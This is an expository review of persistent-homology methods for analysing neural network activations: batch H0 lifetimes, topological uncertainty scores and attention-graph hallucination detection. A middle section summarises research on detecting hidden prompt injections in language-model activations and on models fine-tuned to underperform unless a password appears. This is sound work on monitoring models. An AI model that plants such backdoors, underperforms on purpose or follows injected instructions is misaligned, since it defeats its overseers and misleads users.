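Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way of finding a minimum spanning tree, goes through the links in the same order and keeps a link only if its ends aren't connected yet. It therefore keeps AB, BC and CD, which are exactly the links that end an H0 feature. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the two sets of links match for any number of points. Before each link is added to the complex, the links the algorithm has kept form the same connected pieces as the full complex, so the new link merges two pieces in one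 exactly when it does so in the other.

When several links have the same length, there may be more than one minimum spanning tree, but *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that any of them gives the right lifetimes. Some researchers define the scale as the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points. According to *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026), the lifetimes are then half the link lengths.

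For a batch of n points, this gives

average H0 lifetime = (total length of the minimum spanning tree) / (n − 1)

The average lifetime depends on the distances between activations, so it changes with their scale. If all the activations in the four-point example become 1.5 times as large, the lifetimes become 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and their average rises from 2 to 3, even though the points merge in the same order and the cloud has the same shape.

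In the Sandia data, the midpoint of the interval is 2.37 for CIFAR-100 and 1.62 for the CIFAR-10 test set. Stretching the test activations by a factor of 1.46 would be enough to produce that difference. For MNIST, the factor is 1.31. The results show that unfamiliar images were further apart from one another in activation space, but not that they formed a more complicated shape.

### Separating shape from spread

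The easiest control is to divide each batch's lifetimes by a typical distance between points in that batch. In the four-point example, the average distance over all six pairs is 2.72, and the average lifetime is 0.74 of the average distance both before and after stretching. If CIFAR-100 batches still had higher values after this correction, uniform stretching couldn't be the reason. Two alternatives are to scale every activation vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction, and to measure distance by counting links between neighbours, as Naitzat and colleagues did.

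A cloud can also spread out more in some directions than in others. To control for this, researchers could generate random points with the same mean and covariance as each real batch. The covariance measures how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. If the random points had the same lifetimes as the real ones, the mean and covariance would be enough to explain those lifetimes, without reference to the cloud's shape.

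The number of classes is another possible explanation. A random batch of 150 images contains all ten classes for CIFAR-10 and about 78 of the 100 classes for CIFAR-100. Suppose the network placed every class in a tight cluster, including the classes it had never seen. The minimum spanning tree would then need 9 long links between clusters for CIFAR-10 and about 77 for CIFAR-100, out of 149 in both cases. The average lifetime would be much higher for CIFAR-100 even if all the clusters were equally compact. Drawing 15 images from each of ten CIFAR-100 classes would remove this difference.

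Datta and colleagues report none of these controls. They predicted that familiar data would form one separate piece per class, but the average lifetime is a weak test of this. With ten clear clusters, 140 of the 149 links lie inside clusters, so the average mostly measures how tightly each class is packed. The gaps between classes should affect the longest lifetimes more, but those didn't separate the groups.

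In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) followed a ResNet-18 through training on CIFAR-10. They used one of the controls, scaling every activation vector to length 1. At each saved checkpoint, they added up the H0 lifetimes within each class and averaged the totals across classes. They then compared this average with the network's accuracy on shifted versions of CIFAR-10.

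Checkpoints with shorter H0 lifetimes were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.70 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). So H0 lifetimes contain some information about accuracy even without differences in vector length. But accuracy correlated more strongly with two simple measures, the average length of the activation vectors (−0.91) and their anisotropy (+0.93), which is how strongly they favour particular directions.

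All three correlations may overstate the relationship with accuracy, because accuracy usually rises during training and anything else that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it, whatever the cause. Hazratian and Zia also found that H0 lifetimes were inconsistent predictors under severe shifts and that H1 was sensitive to sampling noise. To check the two graph measures they proposed, they shuffled labels and features and rewired the neighbour graph, and those measures' correlations collapsed or reversed. The same checks would be worth running on lifetimes.

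### "Topological compression" in six language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) used persistent homology to compare language models' activations for ordinary inputs with their activations for inputs that contained hidden malicious instructions. It covered six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families, which are now several generations old.

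At each of five layers, they took the activations at the last token of every input. They drew 64 random batches of 4,096 ordinary inputs and 64 batches of adversarial ones, and summarised the H0 and H1 features of each batch in 41 numbers. These included the average H0 death, the number of loops, and the quartiles of the loops' lifetimes. After they dropped numbers that were strongly correlated with others, a logistic regression classified the held-out batches with an accuracy of 1.00 at every layer they tested, in all six models.

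In Mistral 7B, the average H0 death was the most important number at every layer. It was higher for adversarial batches, which means their points were further apart. The name "topological compression" is therefore a little misleading, since it refers to the adversarial batches having fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. This pattern was common, but in the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the difference in the number of loops changed direction from layer to layer, and two smaller models broke part of the pattern at layer 32.

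Stretching can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't change the number of loops, and for Mistral 7B, ordinary batches had between 4 and 166 more loops than adversarial ones, depending on the layer. But the number of loops also depends on how evenly the points are spread and in how many directions, so random points with matching covariance would be a useful control here too. Fay and colleagues also subtracted a baseline activation from each vector and calculated an average distance based only on the angles between the results. This distance was typically larger for adversarial inputs in the deeper layers, so a much simpler measure also detects some of the extra spread.

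The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging over thousands of inputs makes even tiny differences easy to detect. Suppose a score is higher for adversarial inputs by only a tenth of its standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC on single inputs is about 0.53, barely better than chance. In a batch of 4,096 inputs, the standard deviation of the average is √4096 = 64 times smaller than that of a single score, so the gap between the two kinds of batch is 6.4 standard deviations and the AUROC is practically 1. In the study, batches of just 100 inputs were enough for perfect classification at the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, so the real differences were probably much larger than in this example.

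The batches also overlapped. Fay and colleagues drew 128 batches of 4,096 activations each, about 524,000 in total, from roughly 62,000 inputs. Each input appeared in about eight batches on average, so most inputs in the held-out batches had probably also appeared in training batches. Splitting the inputs into two sets before drawing batches would give a cleaner test.

Simple linear classifiers did almost as well on the harder task of classifying individual activations. The table compares their accuracy on single activations from Mistral 7B with the accuracy of persistent homology on whole batches.

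| Layer | Linear discriminant, single inputs | Logistic regression, single inputs | Persistent homology, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Fay and colleagues write that their summaries generally outperform the linear methods, but the two tasks aren't comparable. The linear discriminant is the better choice for catching these inputs because it takes far less compute and classifies each input individually. Their better argument for persistent homology is that it describes how the two groups differ, which a linear classifier doesn't do.

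A second experiment makes that description look less general. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Batches with and without the password were again perfectly separable, but in Mistral 7B, loops formed at larger scales without the password in the first two layers tested and at larger scales with it in the other three. Without labelled batches, an observer couldn't have used the size of the features to tell which batches came from the underperforming mode.

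The prompt-injection experiment also separated kinds of input, not right and wrong behaviour. A model may follow a hidden instruction, refuse it or ignore it, and all three cases count as adversarial. Fay and colleagues examined these outcomes with a different, non-topological measure. For each input, they took its 30 nearest neighbours and calculated

dispersion = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

where λ₁ is the variance of the neighbours along their main direction and the other λs are the variances along the remaining ones. In the middle layers, the average dispersion was lower for refused instructions than for ordinary inputs. It was higher both for instructions that the model followed and for those that it ignored. So even this measure grouped the most serious failures with cases where the attack had no effect.

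### From batches to single inputs

Datta and colleagues suggest using batches of incoming inputs to detect out-of-distribution data. They didn't score individual images or compare AUROCs with those of other detectors. They also didn't check whether misclassified CIFAR-10 test images had longer H0 lifetimes than correctly classified ones, so the study leaves open whether these lifetimes can predict failure.

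A few unfamiliar images in an ordinary batch would be very hard to notice. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each CIFAR-100 image in a batch of 150 replaces a link of length 1.62 with one of 2.37. A single image then raises the average lifetime by 0.005, while ordinary test batches vary by about 0.1 in either direction. It would take about 19 such images to push a typical batch above the test interval. Fewer might be enough if isolated images were further from their neighbours than this assumes, but the alarm still wouldn't show which images were unfamiliar.

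Batch statistics are better suited to detecting a change in the whole stream of inputs, such as when a factory replaces a camera. A simpler way to detect such a change is to compare the average activations of old and new batches, but neither study tests how well statistics this simple separate the same data.

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, similarly criticize the compression study for depending on batches of one known kind, which prevents it from assessing a single response or working in real time. They instead treat the tokens of one response as the point cloud, remove one retrieved document at a time from the prompt, and measure how much the response's persistence diagrams change. This method works on a single response, but it identifies which document influenced the answer, not whether the answer is wrong.

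Fay and colleagues did one analysis of individual inputs. For each input, they plotted every neuron as a point whose two coordinates were its activations in one layer and the next, then measured the total lifetime of the loops in this cloud. The average total differed between 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial inputs, even after the researchers rescaled the activations to the same mean and variance. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depended on how particular neurons' activations changed from one layer to the next. This is better evidence than the batch results that the activations differ in structure as well as spread, but the researchers report averages for the two groups and no AUROC for single inputs.

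Another way to score a single input is to add it to a fixed batch of familiar ones and see how the H0 lifetimes change. In the four-point example, a new point E at (4, 7) is nearest to D, at a distance of 5. The original points have all joined by a scale of 3, so E joins last, and the lifetimes become 1, 2, 3 and 5. Whenever the new point is further from every familiar point than the longest link in their minimum spanning tree, the only new lifetime is the distance to its nearest neighbour, which a distance-based detector can calculate without topology. To provide more information than that distance, a topological score needs loops or a different kind of graph, such as one built from the network's own connections.

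## Topological uncertainty: scoring one input by its activation graph

A neural network is a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links. Each input sends strong signals along some links and almost nothing along others. Labelling every link with the strength of its signal gives that input's activation graph. Persistent homology can therefore summarise a single input without a batch of others.

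### The first activation graphs

For a link from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, the strength is

s(i, j) = |W(i, j) · x(i)|

where x(i) is the activation of neuron i and W(i, j) is the weight of the link. Taking the absolute value means that a signal that suppresses the next neuron counts as much as one that excites it.

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017), Gebhart and Schrater used such graphs to detect adversarial images. In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton built one graph for the whole network, added its links from strongest to weakest, and recorded the connected pieces that formed. They trained a support vector machine to recognise an image's class from these pieces. They tested it on 2,000 adversarial images that the network had misclassified, and it recovered the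 true class for 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and on whether the images showed digits or clothing.

This is weak evidence for topology. The attacks made only slight changes to each image, designed to fool the network's own output. A separate classifier trained on the pixels might have recovered the class just as often, but Gebhart and colleagues didn't try one. More interestingly, they found that most adversarial images added links to the pieces, and that these links didn't resemble the ones from ordinary images of the wrongly predicted class.

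### From graph to score

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, turned activation graphs into a score for single inputs. They built a separate graph for each pair of adjacent layers instead of one very large graph. The method has four steps:

1. Run the input through the trained network and compute the strength of every link between adjacent layers.
2. In each graph, go through the links from strongest to weakest and keep a link only if it joins two separate pieces. The kept links form a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of the minimum spanning tree that gives the H0 lifetimes of a point cloud. Their strengths, sorted from largest to smallest, are the layer's persistence diagram.
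3. Average these sorted lists, position by position, over the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.
4. For a new input, measure how far its lists are from the averages for its predicted class, and take the mean distance over the layers.

A layer with n inputs and m outputs always gives a list of n + m − 1 values, so any two lists from the same layer have equal length. With N values in each list, the distance between lists w and w′ is

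Dist(w, w′) = √( (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)² )

and the topological uncertainty of input x is

TU(x) = (1/L) Σ Dist(D_ℓ(x), D̄_ℓ,k)

where L is the number of layers, D_ℓ(x) is the list for layer ℓ, k is the predicted class, and D̄_ℓ,k is that class's average list. A high score means that the input activates the network unusually for its predicted class. The score needs neither the right answer for the new input nor the training labels, since the averages use predicted classes too.

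The layer below is a made-up example with two inputs, u and v, and two outputs, A and B. The network picks whichever output is larger. For an input with u = 3 and v = 1, output A is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and output B is −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1, so the prediction is A.

| Link | Weight | Activation | Strength | Effect on the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u–A | 2 | 3 | 6 | joins u and A |
| u–B | −1 | 3 | 3 | joins B to u and A |
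| v–B | 2 | 1 | 2 | joins v to the rest |
| v–A | −1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The new input's diagram is (6, 3, 2). Suppose the network also predicts A for two training inputs, (2, 1) with diagram (4, 2, 2) and (4, 2) with diagram (8, 4, 4). The average of these two diagrams is (6, 3, 3). The new input's diagram differs from this average only in the last position, by 1, so its score is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

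Doubling the new input to (6, 2) produces the same answer with a wider margin, but the diagram becomes (12, 6, 4) and the score rises to 3.92. Like H0 lifetimes, the score depends on the size of the activations as well as their pattern.

### What the diagram keeps and discards

Sorting the strengths discards which neurons they came from. If u = 1 and v = 3, the diagram is again (6, 3, 2), although the network now predicts B. The activations themselves are easy to tell apart, because the training average for class A, (3, 1.5), is 0.5 away from (3, 1) and 2.5 away from (1, 3).

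The remaining values are closer to the raw activations than a reader might expect from the topological vocabulary. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* that a maximum spanning tree always contains the strongest link of every neuron. For input neuron i, the strength of that link is |x(i)| multiplied by the neuron's largest absolute weight, which is fixed once training ends. So in a layer with n inputs and m outputs, n of the n + m − 1 values are the sizes of the activations, each multiplied by a constant. In the example, these are 6 and 2, twice the activations 3 and 1.

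In a layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, 64 of the 73 values are of this kind. Topological uncertainty is therefore similar to an ordinary distance from a class average, calculated after rescaling and sorting the activations. Sorting might help if the same pattern can occur in different neurons, but it might also remove the information that identifies a failure.

Lacombe and colleagues started with a nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from an input's diagram to the closest training diagram with the same predicted class. They then replaced the individual training diagrams with class averages to save storage.

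### Experiments with unfamiliar inputs

Lacombe and colleagues tested the score on two small sets of molecules, MUTAG (188 molecules) and COX2 (467), and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The unfamiliar inputs were other datasets, random graphs with about as many nodes and edges as the real molecules, and images of random noise. They compared the score only with the network's confidence, treating low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The table gives AUROCs, and its fourth column shows the AUROC for confidence when high confidence is treated as the sign instead.

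| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Low confidence | High confidence | Topological uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | random graphs | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 0.310 | 0.690 | 1.000 |
| COX2 | random graphs | 0.014 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| COX2 | MUTAG | 0.011 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.549 | 0.451 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.947 |
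| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.658 |
| CIFAR-10 | DTD (textures) | 0.326 | 0.674 | 0.573 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform noise | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 0.728 | 0.882 |

Topological uncertainty beat low confidence in every row, but in eight of the ten rows the confidence baseline did worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.011 means that confidence separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule, so that high confidence is the warning sign, beats topological uncertainty on house numbers and textures, the two sets of real photographs. However, the reversed rule fails on clothing and digits, and nobody could rely on it without knowing in advance that the network would be overconfident.

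Topological uncertainty rises when an input's activations are unusually strong or weak, whereas the confidence rule flags only low values, which may explain part of the advantage. The distance between an input's raw activations and their class average would also rise in both cases, but Lacombe and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

In another experiment, Lacombe and colleagues used topological uncertainty to choose a network for unlabelled images. They trained 45 networks, one for each pair of digits, and gave them images of two digits without saying which. The five networks with the lowest average topological uncertainty were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a gap of 6.6 points. For images of clothing, the gaps were 12.6 and 4.7 points. They estimate that a perfectly reliable score would give a gap of about 50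 points.

They also flipped up to 500 of the 784 pixels in MNIST test images. As accuracy fell, topological uncertainty rose, while the network's confidence stayed close to 1. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so flipping random ones brightens the image, and stronger activations could explain some of the rise. Blurring the images also raised the score, but in that test confidence fell with accuracy. The researchers warn that the score isn't guaranteed to track accuracy in general.

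### Using the score to predict failure

These experiments used the method to detect unfamiliar inputs or a shift in a whole batch. Fukushima and Kamata (2025) used it to detect wrong answers instead in *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference*. Their network takes the masses and radii of 20 neutron stars and estimates how pressure inside such a star depends on density. They counted an estimate as a failure if its logarithmic error in pressure reached a chosen tolerance at any of the three lowest density steps.

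Fukushima and Kamata computed one average diagram for the network's successes and another for its failures, instead of one for each class. A new input counts as a likely failure if its diagrams are closer to the failure average. At best, this rule correctly classified more than 90% of a set of 500 successes and 500 failures. The result varied with the network's size in ways they couldn't fully explain. The rule was much worse at identifying failures in a network with four hidden layers of 80 neurons than in larger networks or a smaller one with two such layers.

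The balanced test set also makes the rule look more useful than it would be in practice, because only 10% to 20% of estimates were wrong for most tolerances. If 10% of estimates are wrong, a rule that correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures gives as many false warnings as true ones.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the same idea without topology by comparing a question's activations with the averages for right and wrong answers. Fukushima and Kamata could have done this with their network too, but they report no comparison with another detector. Their result is evidence that hidden activations contain information about failure, which simpler methods had already shown for other networks.

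### The 2025 extension to Bayesian networks

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the distance from a class average with a measure of disagreement. They used Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Drawing a value for every weight gives one version of the network, and 30 draws give 30 versions. Their score for an input is the variance of its persistence diagrams across these versions, averaged over the layers:

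pTU(x) = (1/L) Σ Var[D_ℓ(x)]

A permutation test checks whether a dataset is unfamiliar. It measures the difference between the dataset's scores and those of images from the training distribution, then shuffles the scores between the two sets many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original one, and a value below 0.05 counts as detection.

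The networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, and all images were 28 × 28 pixel greyscale. The table gives the p-values.

| Images tested | Network trained on SVHN | Network trained on MNIST | Network trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

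By these numbers, the test detected all nine unfamiliar combinations. But the paper's text describes CIFAR-10 as a miss for the network trained on SVHN, which contradicts the p-value of 0.026. The test also came close to a false alarm on Fashion-MNIST inputs to the network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with a p-value of 0.053.

Yeh and Yang report no AUROC and no comparison with another detector, so we can't tell from their results whether the score is better than existing methods or how well it ranks single images. Their p-values describe whole datasets, and a large enough sample can make a tiny difference significant, as with the batches of activations in the compression study.

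Brightness is a plausible alternative explanation. The first layer's diagram has 847 values, and 784 of them are the brightness of a pixel multiplied by its largest weight in that version of the network. Doubling every pixel's brightness doubles these values and quadruples their variance. The datasets differ a lot in brightness, since digits on a black background are usually darker than photographs. In another experiment, Yeh and Yang added noise and a constant of up to 0.5 to every pixel of Fashion-MNIST, where brightness ranges from 0 to 1. Detection became more likely as the constant grew, but comparing average brightness should detect the same change.

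### Topological summaries against raw graphs

The best evidence for the summaries comes from adversarial images. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, kept only the links whose weights had grown least during training. They expected ordinary images to rely little on these links and adversarial images to rely on them more. They trained a detector on the persistence diagrams of ordinary images and compared it with a "raw graph" detector, which used the strengths of the same links without topology.

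The raw graph worked reasonably well on small networks, but the persistence diagrams did clearly better on larger ones. For one attack on a ResNet trained on SVHN, the diagrams reached an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.776 for local intrinsic dimension, a nearest-neighbour measure, and 0.712 for Mahalanobis distance, a standard distance-based detector.

These results suggest that the summary can make a large graph easier to use. But Goibert and colleagues kept the share of links that worked best for the diagrams, then used the same share for the raw graph. The raw-graph detector also compared very long lists of strengths using a general-purpose similarity function, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-100, the diagrams and local intrinsic dimension both nearly failed against two of the three attacks. In the two simplest settings, counting the points in each diagram worked as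 well as using the whole diagram.

Girrbach and colleagues compared topological uncertainty with MAGDiff, a method that uses all the link strengths in the network's last layer and no spanning tree. Both methods measured how much an image differed from class averages. They had to detect corrupted images in batches of ten, and the table gives the percentage of batches detected.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, topological uncertainty | CIFAR-10, MAGDiff | Fashion-MNIST, topological uncertainty | Fashion-MNIST, MAGDiff |
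|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Blacked-out pixels | 16.3 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Uniform noise | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

MAGDiff did better in six of the eight comparisons, and topological uncertainty did better on blacked-out pixels. Most of these rates are below 5%, the false-alarm rate the test allows, so neither method detected much from ten images. The two methods also use different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spanning tree.

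A result about neural persistence, an older measure, gives more reason for doubt. Neural persistence summarises the spanning trees of a network's weights without using any input. Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and found that the measure hardly changed in any layer after the first. It mostly reflected the variance of the weights, which worked about as well for deciding when to stop training. Activation graphs also depend on the input, so topological uncertainty may not have the same problem, but the same shuffling would be an easy way to check.

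The structure of the tree allows a control that takes less computation. Researchers could multiply each activation by its neuron's largest weight, sort the results, and measure their distance from the class average. If this detected failures as well as topological uncertainty does, the spanning tree would be unnecessary. Repeating the test without sorting would show whether it helps to ignore which neurons are active.

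### Skip connections

Many modern networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's activations past one or more layers and add them back in later. Datta and colleagues argue that a sequence of graphs between adjacent layers can't represent these links. They slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the usual graph methods don't work for such networks, because Lacombe and colleagues allow the score to use only some of the layers. It can still be computed for the last layer of a ResNet, but it then leaves out most of the network, which weakens the main argument for looking beyond the final output.

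Goibert and colleagues had already proposed a solution in 2022. Their procedure computes link strengths for every pair of connected layers, whether or not they are adjacent, and combines them into one graph, so a skip connection becomes an ordinary set of links. In their main ResNet experiments, however, they kept only the last convolutional and linear layers, so the results provide little evidence about whether including skip connections helps.

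Girrbach and colleagues' deep graph persistence also covers the whole network, but for a different reason. It gives each path from an input neuron to an output neuron the strength of its weakest link, then keeps the strongest path for each pair. These paths capture connections across several layers, but they still go through every layer in order. The researchers tested the method on networks without skip connections. Yeh and Yang's 2025 score again treats each pair of adjacent layers separately. The objection can therefore be answered in theory, but these studies don't test the answer on a full network with skip connections.

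For language models, which use skip connections throughout, researchers use attribution graphs. Their nodes include learned features like those of a sparse autoencoder, and their links estimate how much one feature contributes to another, including across non-adjacent layers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of these graphs to detect errors in individual reasoning steps. Changing single features also corrected some faulty steps, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than a difference in graph shape alone.

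*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset, from models that receive retrieved documents with each question. The graphs for correct answers were deeper and drew more evenly on the evidence. The comparison uses simple graph measures such as density (the share of possible links that are present) rather than persistent homology.

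Sorting failures into types seems harder. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures by small Qwen3 models on instruction-following, programming and mathematics tasks, with a detailed graph analysis of 23. No single structural measure separated them into clear groups, though weak groupings would be easy to miss with so few cases. Because the analysis covers only failures, it doesn't contradict the differences between right and wrong answers.

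## Detecting language-model hallucinations from the shape of attention

A language model hallucinates when it gives an answer that is false or that its source text doesn't support. Several detectors try to detect this from the model's attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Like topological uncertainty, they build a separate graph for each input, but the nodes are tokens instead of neurons.

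A detector of this kind uses the topology of attention within a single response. It can flag that response as doubtful, but it doesn't show where the response lies relative to others, so it can't reveal which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

### From attention weights to a graph

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads working in parallel. For each token i, a head assigns a weight a(i, j) to every token j up to and including i, and these weights add up to 1. The larger the weight, the more the head draws on token j when it updates token i. Researchers turn one head's weights into an attention graph by treating tokens as nodes and using 1 − a(i, j) as the distance between tokens i and j, so strongly linked tokens are close together. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such graphs for every response.

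Attention is the only part of a standard language model that moves information between tokens. If a model is supposed to answer from a document in its prompt, but its answer tokens attend little to that document, the answer may be made up. This inference is loose, because a model can attend to the right sentence and misread it, and an answer from memory can be true. The argument is strongest for retrieval-augmented generation, where the prompt contains documents that the answer should follow. It hardly applies to a bare trivia question, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

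### Divergence between prompt and response

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a detector called TOHA. For each graph, TOHA sets the distance between every pair of prompt tokens to zero, which makes the prompt a single piece, and then adds up the finite H0 lifetimes. These lifetimes are the link lengths of a minimum spanning tree, so their sum is the least total length of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of response tokens gives a score between 0 and 1.

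In the invented example below, the prompt has three tokens (p1, p2 and p3) and each of the two responses has two (r1 and r2). The table gives one head's attention for each response.

| Link | Attention, first response | Distance | Attention, second response | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1–p1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| r1–p2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| r1–p3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| r2–p1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
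| r2–p2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| r2–p3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| r2–r1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first response, r1 joins the prompt at a distance of 0.3 and r2 joins r1 at 0.5. The total is 0.8, or 0.4 per token. In the second, r1 and r2 join each other at 0.6, and r2 then joins p1 at 0.7, which connects both to the prompt. The total is 1.3, or 0.65 per token, so the second response is more loosely tied to the prompt.

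A much simpler score, the sum of each response token's shortest link to an earlier token, gives nearly the same result. These links also connect everything to the prompt, so their total can never be smaller than the divergence. The total is again 0.8 for the first response, but it is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for the second, because r1 must now be connected by its own link to p1.

The two scores differ only when an earlier token reaches the prompt through a later one, as r1 does here. But information in these models flows only forwards, so r1 can't have received anything through r2. Bazarova and colleagues don't report whether the simpler score detects hallucinations equally well, which would be worth testing.

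### Choosing the heads

Most attention heads are not involved in copying facts from a document. To find the useful ones, Bazarova and colleagues start with a small labelled set. For each head, they subtract the average divergence of supported answers from that of unsupported answers, and rank the heads by the difference. They then try averaging the divergence over the top one to ten heads, and keep the number of heads that gives the best AUROC on the labelled set. The same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated the answers best on all three datasets they compared.

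Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which match the current text to an earlier occurrence and copy what came after it. When there is no match, such a head tends to attend to the first token instead, and the researchers often saw this in hallucinated answers. This is a little puzzling, because the first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it should lower the divergence. Perhaps the attention is still weaker than it would be for a real match, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

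TOHA needs few labels. The main experiments used 100, and performance was mostly stable with 50. Researchers can also identify copying heads without any hallucination labels. On CoQA and MS MARCO, respectively, the four strongest copying heads gave AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.62 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.77 and 0.66 for Mistral-7B.

### How well TOHA works

The table compares TOHA with SelfCheckGPT, a method that generates more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with the first. Each cell gives TOHA's AUROC, then SelfCheckGPT's with 20 extra answers. MS MARCO contains long answers to questions, CoQA and SQuAD contain short answers about a passage, and the other two datasets contain news summaries.

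| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
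| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.72 |

TOHA scored higher in 13 of the 21 comparisons and SelfCheckGPT in seven. On the two newest models, both from 2024, neither method was clearly better. TOHA was about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT, even when SelfCheckGPT generated only one extra answer.

The very high scores on CoQA and SQuAD depend on how the researchers chose the answers. They counted an answer as supported only if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as unsupported if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o also judged it a hallucination. They left out everything in between, which makes the task easier. SQuAD's reference answers are also phrases taken word for word from the passage, so the supported answers are copies, which copying heads are well suited to recognising. On MS MARCO and CNN/DM, where people labelled the full answers,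 TOHA reached only 0.56 to 0.76. Bazarova and colleagues attribute the weaker results on long answers to hallucinated tokens making up a small part of the text.

There is some evidence that the divergence contains more information than ordinary attention statistics. A classifier trained on the divergences of all heads in Mistral-7B reached 0.86 on MS MARCO and 0.98 on CoQA. The best of the other features tested, which included attention entropy and the spectral norm, reached 0.77 on both. For Llama-2-7B, the lead was large on CoQA (0.96 against 0.70) but only 0.02 on MS MARCO. TOHA also beat the ratio of attention on the prompt to attention on the response in all four comparisons when both used the same procedure for choosing heads.

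The comparison with a linear probe is less convincing. A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually trained on a model's hidden activations. With 100 labels for each method on Llama-2-13B, the probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 and TOHA's from 0.56 to 0.92. TOHA was ahead on every dataset, but the paper doesn't specify the probe's inputs, and the probe always scored within 0.02 of a simple entropy baseline. One hundred labels is also very few for a probe with thousands of inputs. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a line between the average activations for right and wrong answers, which might work better with so few labels. Bazarova and colleagues didn't compare TOHA with a distance-based detector or with Laplacian eigenvalues, the strongest spectral features of attention in later comparisons.

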